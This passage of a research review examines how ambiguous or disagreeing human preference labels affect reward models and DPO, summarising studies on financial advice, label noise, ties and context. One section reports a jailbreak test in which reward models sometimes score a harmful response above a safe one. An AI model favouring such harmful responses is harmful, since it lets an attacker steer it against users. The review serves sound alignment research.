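| A clarifying question and the client's reply | 1.9 points | 112% |

Without help, the models followed the new answer either way because they could not tell mistakes from real changes. The warning roughly halved their response to both. The question almost eliminated their response to mistakes and slightly strengthened their response to real changes. Putting the question and reply into a single prompt worked nearly as well as a conversation, so the improvement came from the extra information.

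The conditions were ideal because the researchers wrote both the question and the replies, and the replies were unambiguous. A real client might be unsure, or might defend a mistaken choice, as some of Wu's participants did when they gave reasons for choices they hadn't made. An AI adviser would also have to notice that it needed to ask a question.

More questions don't always help. In the European sample, the researchers also gave the models each person's answers to three questions about how likely they were to make particular investments. The models' advice then changed less when the risk rating changed, but for most models it also differed less between people, so it was no more stable relative to those differences. A well-designed set of questions about risk, rather than about specific products, might do better.

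### What people reward in advice

A preference label records what an annotator liked, which can differ from how well the advice fits the client. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested this in a laboratory study with 64 participants. Each participant played an investor described in a short narrative, such as a retiree-like figure who wants steady dividends or a risk-taker who looks for undervalued companies. An AI adviser interviewed them about their preferences and discussed a series of companies with them. The participants then rated each company as an investment.

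The researchers measured advice quality by comparing these ratings with a financial expert's scores, which counted how many of the investor's three preferences each company met. Participants who compared an extroverted adviser with a conscientious one preferred the extroverted adviser, were more satisfied with it and felt more emotional trust in it, although its advice was worse. This result comes from only part of the sample, because the researchers randomly assigned the 64 participants to either this comparison or one about personalisation. The participants were also acting out someone else's preferences with no money at stake, which may have made poor advice harder to notice.

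Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, isolated the effect of wording. For each of eight financial decisions, such as whether to pay off a debt or sell a concentrated stock holding, they wrote one recommendation in three styles. The AI style was neutral and analytical, the expert style was measured and based on principles, and the peer style was conversational and drew on experience. The facts, figures and core reasoning stayed the same, although independent checkers found some extra information in five of the eight sets, mostly in the anecdotes of the peer versions. Each of 285 US adults ranked the three versions for one decision.

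The expert style came first for 47.4% of participants, the peer style for 29.1% and the AI style for 23.5%. The expert style's lead is far too large to be due to chance. Yet participants agreed very little. Kendall's W, which is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking and 0 if there is no shared order, was 0.065. This corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.06 between two people's rankings. Two participants picked at random would have the same favourite style about 36% of the time, compared with 33% if everyone chose at random.

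Some of the disagreement may arise because people ranked advice on different decisions, and a style that suits debt repayment may not suit stock-picking. But as with length, people can favor one style on average even when they agree very little, and a reward model trained on enough of these labels would learn to score the expert style higher.

*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026), another paper by the same researchers, almost certainly uses the same participants, so it is not independent confirmation. Both papers describe 285 participants with identical figures for age, gender, risk tolerance and use of AI. This one covers the rating task from the experiment and leaves out the rankings.

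The ratings help explain the rankings. Participants rated the expert style above the AI style on nine of ten measures. They rated its fit to the client's situation 0.39 standard deviations higher, although both versions recommended the same thing. The researchers also presented some texts under a false source. Attributing the AI-style text to a certified financial planner, instead of giving no source, raised its ratings for fit and overall quality by 0.47 standard deviations each. When an annotator chooses advice because it seems more personal, the label may therefore reflect the advice's tone or supposed author.

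People can agree much more when the advice itself differs. In *Fund2Persona*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) built AI advisers from the filings of 69 US funds, each following a real fund's approach to investing. The advisers held simulated conversations with 50 investors, and an AI judge compared the adviser that best matched each investor with several alternatives. Fifteen people, five of them finance professionals, each judged ten pairs of conversations. They chose the same winner as the AI judge 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

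This figure measures agreement between people and an AI judge, not among people. If each person disagreed with the judge independently, two people would agree about 66% of the time, or more if they tended to disagree with the judge on the same pairs. Some comparisons were also meant to be easy because they included an adviser whose approach conflicted with the investor's needs. The AI judge preferred the matched adviser to these advisers 87% of the time by the end of the conversation. The evaluators couldn't declare a tie, so we can't tell from the study how many of the remaining pairs they found close.

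None of these studies trained a model on preference labels for investment advice. Park and colleagues revised the written descriptions given to their models but did not change the models. Any claim about how such labels would affect a trained model is therefore inferred from research on other kinds of text. If the results on length and agreement carry over, a model trained on choices like those in the style rankings would learn to sound like a financial planner, whatever it recommended.

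### Facts that would settle the $20,000 question

Rumpf and colleagues asked participants to tick the facts about an investor that they considered applicable. Of the professionals, 75% ticked age, 71% income, 69% risk tolerance and 64% the amount to invest. Fewer ticked the security of the investor's income (54%) or debt on property (44%), and only 8% ticked gender. Members of the public ticked fewer facts, but the same four were among those they ticked most often.

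These facts are useful for deciding how much to hold in stocks but less useful for deciding how quickly to buy them, which is where responses A and B differ. None of the studies compared investing all at once with investing in instalments, so the table below is based on reasoning from the two responses, not on measurements.

| Fact about the asker | Better response | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Needs the money within a year or two | Neither | A fall in the market could leave too little time to recover |
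| Has costly credit card debt or no emergency savings | Neither yet | Paying off the debt or building up savings should come first |
| Sold everything in the last crash | B | Smaller purchases may make it easier to stay invested |
| Held on through the last crash and wants the highest expected return | A | Waiting usually means missing some of the gain |
| Is 35, or has a high income | Open | Either fact may support more stocks, but not a particular speed |
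| Calls their willingness to take risks "average" | Open | The answer is compatible with both responses and may change |
| Already has a large portfolio | Open | The choice makes little difference to their total wealth |

The two rows that recommend neither response are a problem for pairwise labels. Unless the interface allowed annotators to reject both responses, an annotator who knew the asker needed the money next year would have to choose A or B, and the label would record which unsuitable advice was less harmful.

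Even a decisive fact about the asker helps less if it is recorded inaccurately. In the earlier example of two equal groups, 90% of one and 10% of the other preferred response A. If the record put a fifth of each group in the wrong one, the shares would be 74% and 26%. Past behaviour, such as selling in a crash, is probably a better basis for grouping askers than a single answer about risk, because the asker can check it against an old account statement.

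Some askers could reasonably follow either response, even when all the facts about them are known. One example is a 40-year-old with a secure job, six months of savings and no experience of a market crash. Two careful advisers might recommend different responses to this person because of how they invest their own money, so a single label would depend on which adviser the developer asked.

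## Tests of methods that discount or drop ambiguous labels

If a label depends on which annotator the developer asked, an obvious remedy is to give it less influence on training. Developers can let annotators answer "about the same" or "slightly better", use a loss function that allows for labeling mistakes, or remove pairs that look ambiguous. Researchers have tested all of these approaches, but mostly on pairs with a clear winner.

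### Recording ties and slight preferences

Recording only the winner of each comparison omits how strong the preference was, and some developers also discard the weaker preferences. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's annotators for Llama 3 graded each preference on four levels, and that Meta merged the two strongest levels and discarded pairs with the two weakest.

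Liu and colleagues instead turn each answer into a number Z between 0 and 1, and fit the reward model with

loss = −Z log logistic(r_A − r_B) − (1 − Z) log logistic(r_B − r_A).

If the annotator simply prefers A, Z is 1 and the loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. A tie counts as 0.5, so the loss is lowest when the scores are equal. "Slightly better" counts as 0.75, so the loss is lowest at a reward gap of 1.1. On the $20,000 pair, a tie therefore keeps the scores close from the start, whereas forced choices do so only once enough of them cancel out.

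Liu and colleagues proved that graded answers, such as "slightly better", give a model less random variation to fit, provided that the average answer for each pair equals the share of people who prefer A. Real annotators may not meet this condition. If everyone finds A slightly better because it is one sentence shorter, and "slightly better" is scored as 0.75, the average answer is 0.75 even though 100% of people prefer A. The researchers suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response. Annotators would then have to predict other people's choices, and the study didn't test whether annotators can do this.

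The experiments used simulated labels. A reward model with 27 billion parameters supplied a probability for each pair, and the researchers drew labels from that probability at different levels of detail. They then trained two small reward models and measured their accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training labels | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Winner only | 76.7% | 82.4% |
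| Winner or tie | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement came from adding a tie. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, however, even exact probabilities raised accuracy by about half a point at most.

The researchers also varied the share of ties among 32,768 training pairs. When every pair was a tie, the reward models did no better than chance, because giving every response the same score fits such data perfectly. With 25% to 75% ties, the models were slightly more accurate on held-out pairs than with no ties, and their accuracy on RewardBench showed no consistent change.

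Ties had a larger effect on confidence. Treating every pair as a toss-up gives a loss of 0.69. Without ties in training, the Llama model's loss was 1.04 and the Gemma model's was 6.48, so both were overconfident enough to do worse than that baseline. With 25% to 75% ties, the losses fell to between 0.33 and 0.61.

### The case for forcing a choice

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, deliberately gave annotators no option to call a tie, so that they would look for small differences instead of avoiding a choice. Three to five annotators compared each pair of responses from HelpSteer2 and rated one slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could also reject both responses as invalid.

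Even when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators preferred one overall 45.5% of the time. But they may have chosen some slight preferences just to break ties. Annotators slightly preferred the second response in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%. They may have favoured whichever response they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses, which also had higher helpfulness ratings.

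The researchers then averaged the three most similar answers for each pair and rounded the result. They dropped 10% of pairs because even these three answers were too far apart, and another 22% because the average rounded to zero, which is a tie. For example, two slight preferences for one response and one for the other round to zero. The researchers had ruled out ties, so the ones they dropped came from averaging. Weighted kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.878, but removing the answers and pairs with the most disagreement was bound to raise it.

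Wang and colleagues tried two ways of using the strength of a preference, which they coded as 1, 2 or 3. Multiplying the Bradley-Terry loss by the strength raised a 70-billion-parameter reward model's RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7. Requiring a larger reward gap for stronger preferences left the score at 91.5. When they applied the unmodified loss and both variants to DPO, the three resulting models scored between 52.6 and 52.9 on a test of difficult chat prompts, with a margin of error of almost three points.

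Multiplying each pair's loss by the strength of the preference has the same effect as repeating strong preferences in the data. A slight preference then has a third of the influence of a strong one, but its loss keeps falling as the reward gap widens. With a soft label of 0.75, the loss would rise once the gap passed 1.1.

### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If annotators reverse a known share of labels at random, a developer can correct the loss so that the errors cancel on average. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, do this by combining the ordinary DPO loss on the recorded label, L(w, l), with the loss on the opposite label, L(l, w). With a flip rate of e, the robust loss is

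[(1 − e) L(w, l) − e L(l, w)] / (1 − 2e).

Suppose response A is truly better, the model currently gives it a 75% chance of winning, and e is 20%. The ordinary loss is 0.29 for a label that favours A and 1.39 for one that favours B. The robust loss for an A label is

(0.8 × 0.29 − 0.2 × 1.39) / 0.6 = −0.08,

and for a B label it is 1.75. Since 80% of the labels favour A, the average is 0.8 × (−0.08) + 0.2 × 1.75 = 0.29, the same as with error-free labels. The table repeats the calculation for other flip rates.

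| Flip rate | Loss if the label favours A | Loss if the label favours B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.29 | 1.39 | 0.29 |
| 20% | −0.08 | 1.75 | 0.29 |
| 40% | −1.9 | 3.6 | 0.29 |
| 49% | −27 | 28 | 0.29 |

The estimate is correct on average, but when the label error rate e is near 50%, it is a small difference between two very large numbers. A few extra mistakes in either direction can therefore outweigh the signal. Chowdhury and colleagues found that the number of labels needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)², which is undefined at exactly 50%.

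The correction can also make a single arbitrary label more harmful. Ordinary DPO's loss levels off at zero as the model becomes certain of the recorded winner. The robust loss has no lower limit because it subtracts the loss on the opposite label, which keeps growing. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this in their proof by limiting the size of the model's parameters. They acknowledge that robust DPO pushes harder than DPO in the wrong direction when a label is wrong, and rely on the larger number of correct labels to outweigh this, but a $20,000 pair with one label has no other labels to outweigh it.

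Researchers tested robust DPO by training a small model to continue film reviews positively. A sentiment classifier supplied the correct labels, and the researchers reversed 40% of them. Robust DPO reached an average sentiment score of 0.99, the same as DPO with correct labels. Ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and IPO 0.82. But the researchers had first removed every pair whose scores differed by 0.1 or less, so the experiment contained few close pairs. On Anthropic's data, with an assumed flip rate of 10%, robust DPO improved Llama 2's win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO.

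### Estimating a flip rate for each pair

Annotators probably make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip* therefore estimates a separate flip probability, ε, for each pair, based on the length of the responses, how predictable their text is, and the reward gap. If the policy's own scores give the recorded winner a probability q, the predicted probability of the label is

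(1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q).

Training alternates between improving the policy and improving the estimates of ε. When the policy is undecided about a pair, a label with ε = 20% has 60% of the influence it has in ordinary DPO, and a label with ε = 40% has 20%. At 50% the label has no influence, and above 50% it pushes the policy towards the rejected response.

The researchers reversed some of the labels in UltraFeedback, trained a model with one billion parameters, and measured its accuracy on clean test pairs.

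| Method | No labels reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| Robust DPO | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| Separate flip rate for each pair | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

Robust DPO did worse than ordinary DPO when 40% of the labels were reversed, presumably because it assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. The new method lost almost no accuracy, but the test favored it because the reversals depended on features such as length, and the method used length to find them. The researchers had also removed pairs with similar quality scores before reversing any labels, leaving 42,400 of 61,100 pairs. Without added errors, the new method's responses won 66.9% of comparisons with the starting model's, against 67.0% for DPO.

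The researchers proved that the estimates of ε converge quickly if the policy already predicts people's true preferences, which is what training is supposed to achieve. In practice, they train the estimator early because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise errors. At that stage, an unusual but sincere preference shared by a group of annotators could look much like mistakes.

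### Votes from several reward models

An influential early study, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), used reward models to check the labels they were trained on. It trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data, each with the pairs in a different order. For every pair, it calculated the average amount by which the models scored the chosen response above the rejected one, and called this preference strength. Preference strength was negative for about 25% of pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher.

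In one such pair, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test. The annotator chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice, and the preference strength was −5.86. In another, a user wanted help with a running routine. Both responses asked what kind of running or program the user had in mind, and the preference strength was 0.0027.

GPT-4 agreed with the original label for 95.6% of the 500 validation pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of those with strength near zero, and 16.4% of those with the lowest. The researchers then trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the training data. Models trained on the lowest fifth did worse than chance, and reversing those labels improved them. Models trained on the next fifth were right about half the time.

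The conference version, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), replaced each label with a soft label equal to the logistic function of its preference strength. The running pair becomes a tie, and the study pair becomes a near-certain preference for the advice. In the earlier report, GPT-4 compared a policy trained with soft labels to one trained with ordinary labels. The soft-label policy won 69% of the comparisons for harmlessness and lost 7%. For helpfulness, it won 24%, lost 16% and tied 60%.

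The study pair was almost certainly mislabeled. But Anthropic's data combines helpfulness and harmlessness labels, so a negative strength could also mean that the annotator was judging by the other criterion. A strength near zero is ambiguous too, because small reward gaps did not identify the pairs that annotators disagreed on in MultiPref.

### Keeping only large reward gaps

A simpler approach is to discard pairs with small reward gaps. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained a reward model on Anthropic's data, then trained a second one on the pairs with the largest gaps. They used the second reward model to train three language models and had GPT-4 compare those models' responses with the chosen responses in the test data.

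| Language model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest gaps | Share of pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA, 3 billion parameters | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

The researchers reported the best result from several subset sizes, which favours both the largest-gap subsets and the random subsets over the full data. But the largest-gap subsets beat random subsets of the same size at nearly every size they tried. They also saw gains with DPO.

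The paper's theoretical explanation is less convincing. It compares the loss on a single label with the loss on the true split of opinion, and finds that they differ most for close pairs. But the calculation assumes that the recorded winner is always the more popular response. If 55% of people prefer A, 45% of single labels will favour B, and the errors cancel over many similar pairs. The reward models trained on the pairs with the largest gaps were also more confident than those trained on random subsets, but only about as accurate.

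### Weighting labels by a small model's confidence

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) uses a small model to reduce the number of human labels needed. The small model learns from 30% of the human labels, then labels the remaining pairs. Each of those pairs has a weight of 2(p − 0.5) in training a larger model, where p is the small model's estimate of the probability that its chosen response wins. The weight is 0.9 when p is 95%, 0.1 when p is 55%, and 0 when p is 50%.

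The table compares this with DPO on all the human labels. The figures show how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's response higher than the response from the model before preference training.

| Data | OPT 1.3B, all human labels | OPT 1.3B, weighted | Qwen2.5 7B, all human labels | Qwen2.5 7B, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 69.2% | 72.9% | 65.7% | 72.0% |
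| Anthropic, helpfulness | 70.2% | 72.7% | 58.5% | 70.8% |
| Anthropic, both | 71.9% | 69.9% | 72.7% | 75.2% |
| Reddit summaries | 54.2% | 59.5% | 63.4% | 64.4% |

The method won seven of the eight comparisons. In another test, 20% of the human labels gave about the same result as the full set (70.3% against 69.7%). The small models agreed with held-out human labels on Anthropic's data only 63–69% of the time, so their advantage is probably that they are more consistent, learning the general pattern in the human labels and leaving out much of the random variation.

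Afzali and colleagues also tested a weight that never falls below 0.5. With this floor, the average score for the Qwen models on Anthropic's data fell from 72.7% to 69.4%, which suggests that reducing the influence of close pairs helps. Weighting also did better than keeping only the most confident 30% or 40% of pairs.

However, the researchers ran each experiment once, and the comparison with human labels is not quite fair. Before preference training, each larger model learned to imitate the responses that either people or the small model had chosen. The scores measure improvement from these different starting points, so a model that started out worse could improve more.

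Weighting doesn't remove a slight bias either. Suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs, 55% of people would choose the longer response. Human labels would favour the longer response about 550 times and the shorter one 450 times, a difference of 100. A small model that has learned this bias would pick the longer response all 1,000 times, and with a weight of 0.1 each, those labels also add up to 100. Both sets of labels initially widen the reward gap between longer and shorter responses at the same rate, but the human labels stop widening it at 0.2, while the weighted labels keep widening it because they all favour the longer response.

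### Mistakes and even splits can produce the same labels

All the corrections applied after labelling depend on knowing which labels are wrong, and one label per pair can't show this. Suppose a reward model correctly predicts 800 of 1,000 labels. Perhaps everyone would agree on every pair, and the other 200 labels are annotators' mistakes. Or perhaps everyone would agree on 600 pairs and people are evenly split on the other 400, half of which happened to get the label the model predicted.

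Reversing the 200 unexpected labels repairs the data in the first case. In the second case, the labels on the 400 close pairs were split roughly evenly, and the reversal makes them all agree with the reward model's ranking. Reducing the weight of the 200 labels has the same effect to a lesser degree.

The assumed flip rate, e, also determines how strong a slight preference appears. If 55% of the labels on a group of similar pairs favour A, the corrected preference for A is (0.55 − e) / (1 − 2e). The last column below shows how often a policy that initially gave A half the time would give A after training with β = 0.1.

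| Assumed flip rate | Corrected preference for A | Reward gap | Policy gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 0.2 | 88% |
| 10% | 56% | 0.25 | 93% |
| 40% | 75% | 1.1 | over 99.9% |
| 45% | 100% | infinite | 100% |

The labels fit all four rows equally well. Chowdhury and colleagues assume the developer knows the flip rate, and suggest choosing it in practice by cross-validation (trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data). But held-out labels from the same annotators have the same ambiguity. As with the published estimates of label error, the flip rate depends on what the developer counts as correct.

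More labels on each pair would help. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating how annotators split on a fairly close pair to within 10 percentage points takes between 28 and 97 annotations, depending on the split and the confidence required. They consider this too expensive for a whole dataset. Before choosing a correction, a developer could collect that many labels for a small sample and have some annotators label the same pairs twice, to find out whether mistakes or real disagreement are more common.

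### Behaviour on the dropped questions

The main criticism of dropping close pairs is that a trained model will still have to answer the questions in them, using what it learned from easier pairs. Suppose the remaining pairs about investing mostly contrast a response that warns about losses with one that promises guaranteed profits. A reward model could learn to reward warnings and then, given two reasonable responses, score one higher because it mentions a crash. No annotator would have expressed that preference, but later training could strengthen it.

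The argument for dropping arbitrary labels is that they give no useful guidance. If a coin toss decided the label on the $20,000 pair, removing that label loses no information and prevents the model from memorising it. Dropping close pairs may also reduce systematic bias in the labels, since tie-breakers influence close pairs the most.

This defence works for an isolated pair but less well for hundreds of similar ones, because together their conflicting labels show that the two strategies deserve similar scores. Recording the pairs as ties would keep that information. Lin and colleagues found that performance fell when they kept less than about half of the data. They attribute this to the reward model learning a simplified version of people's preferences.

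None of these studies measured how the trained models answered contested questions. A direct test would be to train three models on the same data, one with the close pairs left as labelled, one with them recorded as ties and one with them removed, and count how often each model recommends investing the $20,000 at once.

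## Tests of methods that model disagreement or supply missing context

Even if a developer keeps the $20,000 question in the training data and knows that people split almost evenly over the two responses, the trained model could recommend one strategy to everyone, explain both, or ask about the person's savings. Researchers have tested several methods of giving a model the information it needs to choose among these options. Some methods predict how much people will disagree about a response. Others add facts about the asker, written criteria, or a record of one person's earlier choices.

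### Predicting a spread as well as a score

An ordinary reward model gives each response one score, so it treats two responses that everyone finds equally good like two that divide people into opposing camps. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores instead. In the mean-and-variance version, each response has a mean score μ and a spread σ (the standard deviation), and the scores that different annotators would give follow a bell curve. The predicted chance of preferring response A is

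P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)).

Φ turns any number into a probability, with Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1) = 0.84. A second version, called categorical, gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores.

The researchers used these predictions to calculate what share of the variation in scores the text explains. With the mean-and-variance model, this share was 0.89 for Anthropic's helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 for its harmlessness labels alone, but 0.53 for the two combined. The drop showed that something outside the text affected the combined labels, although the model had no data on which criterion each annotator had used.

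They then repeated their jailbreak test, ranking responses by the 1st percentile of the predicted scores (about μ − 2.3σ). To rank highly, a response has to score well even with the judges who like it least.

| Reward model, trained on both kinds of label | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
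| Mean and variance, ranked by 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came only from the cautious ranking, since both new models did worse than the ordinary one when ranked by the mean. The reward model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful response higher just 3.7% of the time, so recording the criterion is safer where a developer can do it. The cautious ranking also suits this test unusually well because one response in every pair was harmful. On the $20,000 question, it would favour whichever response the fewest people strongly dislike, which could be a vague one.

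### Finding the contested pairs

Small reward gaps did not identify the pairs that divided annotators in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. *Diverging Preferences* tried to identify them with a mean-and-variance model trained on every annotator's judgment, including ties and the strength of each preference. The model treats a difference of less than 0.5 between the two scores as a tie, a difference of 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. When the means are equal, most annotators should call a tie if the variances are small, but there should be significant preferences on both sides if the variances are large.

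The team again measured success by AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Mean and variance, winners only | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, all answers | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Probabilities for ratings from 1 to 5 | – | 0.648 |

The best new model beat the ordinary one by about 0.16 on each dataset. Learning from all the answers did not reduce accuracy on MultiPref, where the new model correctly predicted annotators' choices 66.4% of the time and the ordinary model 66.3%. The version that learned only from winners was correct 53.3% of the time.

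An AUROC of 0.615 is still low for practical use. About 11% of all MultiPref pairs had significant preferences on both sides. If the model's scores for contested and agreed pairs each follow a bell curve, and a developer flags the fifth of pairs that look most contested, only about 17% of the flagged pairs will be contested. That may be good enough to decide where to pay for extra annotators, but a developer who discarded the flagged pairs would mostly lose good data.

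### Why winners alone don't reveal the spread

Records of which response won each comparison contain little information about the spread. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that multiplying every mean and every spread by the same number does not change the predicted choices. For example, means of 1 and 0 with spreads of 1 give a prediction that 76% of people prefer the first response, and means of 10 and 0 with spreads of 10 give the same prediction.

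An even split is harder still to interpret because it implies equal means but is consistent with any spread. The labels on the $20,000 pair would look the same whether nobody cared much about the choice or half the population strongly preferred each option.

Fang and colleagues add a second kind of label, called an anchor, which records whether a response is above a low quality threshold and whether it is above a high one. In effect, each response is bad, acceptable or good. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the thresholds, and let z₁ and z₂ be the values for which Φ(z₁) and Φ(z₂) equal the shares of judgments above each. Then

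σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁.

Two thresholds are enough to determine the two unknowns for a response, its mean and its spread. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of judgments put a response above 0 and 16% put it above 1, its mean and spread are both 0.5. If the shares are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0.5 but the spread is about 2.

Small Llama models trained on MultiPref reached 78% to 82% accuracy on RewardBench with anchors, compared with 73.2% for a mean-and-variance model without anchors and 71.7% for an ordinary model. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the ordinary model scored 59.3% and one of the anchored models scored 58.2%. Choosing among several responses by a low percentile instead of the mean also led to better responses when the model had anchors, as judged by a larger reward model.

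However, the anchors in these experiments came from an existing reward model or an AI judge, not from people. The model or judge scored each response once, and the researchers split the scores at two cut-offs. The predicted spread may therefore partly reflect how hard those scores are to predict, and some of the gain in accuracy may come from copying a stronger model. Asking several annotators whether each response is bad, acceptable or good would measure human disagreement more directly.

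A bell curve also has only one peak, so if half of people love a response and half hate it, the curve shows a wide spread around a middling score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) predicts a probability for each rating, which allows two peaks. But its loss moves the chosen response towards the top rating and the rejected one towards the bottom. With one label per pair, it could still learn a confident preference when the annotator chose at random.

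### Weaker training on subjective pairs

A simpler approach keeps a single score but trains more strongly on pairs that most people would agree on. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, distinguish two kinds of subjective pair: those where the prompt has several correct answers, as the $20,000 question does, and those where the responses are paraphrases of each other, so neither is clearly better.

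To estimate how contested each training pair was, the researchers had Llama 3 70B choose a winner ten times, with some randomness in its output. They turned the votes into a margin,

m = |votes for A − 5| / 5,

which is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.2 for a 6–4 vote and 0 for a 5–5 vote. They then trained a reward model with the loss

−log logistic(r_chosen − r_rejected − m).

When the two scores are equal, a unanimous pair pushes them apart about 1.5 times as strongly as a 5–5 pair. The 5–5 pair has a margin of 0, so its loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and a single label on it still widens the score gap without limit. A soft label of 0.5 would instead pull the gap back to zero.

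Three annotators estimated, for each of 150 pairs, how many people out of ten would prefer each response. On pairs with several correct answers, the correlation between these estimates and the reward model's predictions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On pairs with one correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. The largest gain, from 0.25 to 0.38, was on pairs with several correct answers in datasets that the model had not trained on. There were only 34 of these pairs, too few to rule out chance.

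The results support calling reward models weak on only the first kind of subjective pair, although the paper's abstract describes them as weak on both. For paraphrases, the second kind, the ordinary model's correlation (0.63) was about the same as for other pairs (0.64), and its average error was smaller. This makes sense because reward models usually give similar scores to similar texts.

### Adding facts about the asker

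If annotators disagree because they imagine different askers, describing the asker should help them agree. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Contextualized Evaluations*, using prompts from five public datasets. GPT-4o classified 76% of 3,580 prompts as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information, with some prompts in more than one category. Three AI models all judged that more context was necessary for 1,881 prompts. The researchers had the models write follow-up questions with possible answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", one question was whether the user has hypertension.

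People then compared responses from three pairs of chatbots. Each pair had 100 examples, and three people judged each example. The figures below show how often a person's answer matched the most common answer for that example.

| Chatbots compared | No context | Context for annotators | Context for annotators and chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
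| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |

Only the largest increase, from 66.0% to 74.7%, is statistically significant. The percentages also overstate agreement. Three people choosing at random between two responses would average 75% on this measure, or 63% if a tie were a third option. Even with context, people may not have agreed much more than they would by chance.

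When both the annotators and the chatbots had the context, the share of examples where most annotators chose a tie rose from 11% to 14% for the first pair of chatbots, from 4% to 20% for the second and from 7% to 16% for the third. In these cases, context seems to have shown people that either response would do. With AI judges, ties fell from 6–8% to less than 1%. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that the AI judges checked each response against the stated requirements, which magnified small differences.

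Reward models can also use context, provided it is accurate. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) show that the error in a predicted reward gap is at most the model's error when it has the right context plus the difference between its predictions for the right context and for the context it guessed. In the earlier example of askers with and without savings, the correct gaps were about 2.2 in opposite directions, so a model that predicts both gaps perfectly but guesses the wrong group will be off by about 4.4.

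The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which a change of context reverses which response is better. Without the context, a model can do no better than chance. An ordinary reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the better response 86.7% of the time when the context was a short criterion, such as a formal tone, and 74.9% of the time when the context described the user's situation. Training on such examples raised its accuracy to 98.5% and 96.2%, respectively.

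The gains on real votes from Chatbot Arena were much smaller. When GPT-4 wrote a plausible context for each prompt, the trained model's accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. It rose to 90.9% when GPT-4 could see which response the person had chosen before writing the context, but that context may have revealed the choice. These results suggest that guessing the missing facts from the prompt adds little and that they usually have to come from the person asking.

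Models also sometimes fail to follow the context they are given. When Pitis and colleagues instructed models to give higher ratings to low-quality responses, in 39% of the Arena pairs GPT-4 Turbo still favoured the response that people had preferred. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 70%.

### Written criteria instead of bare choices

A rubric can make the reasons for a judgment explicit, but it doesn't necessarily make the judgment more accurate. *JudgmentBench* had 51 lawyers evaluate answers that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. When the lawyers chose between two answers, they picked the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time. When they scored answers with rubrics written by legal experts, the answer meant to be better scored higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. On any single criterion, two answers received the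 same points in about three quarters of comparisons. Scoring an answer took a median of 4.7 minutes, while choosing between two took 1.9 minutes.

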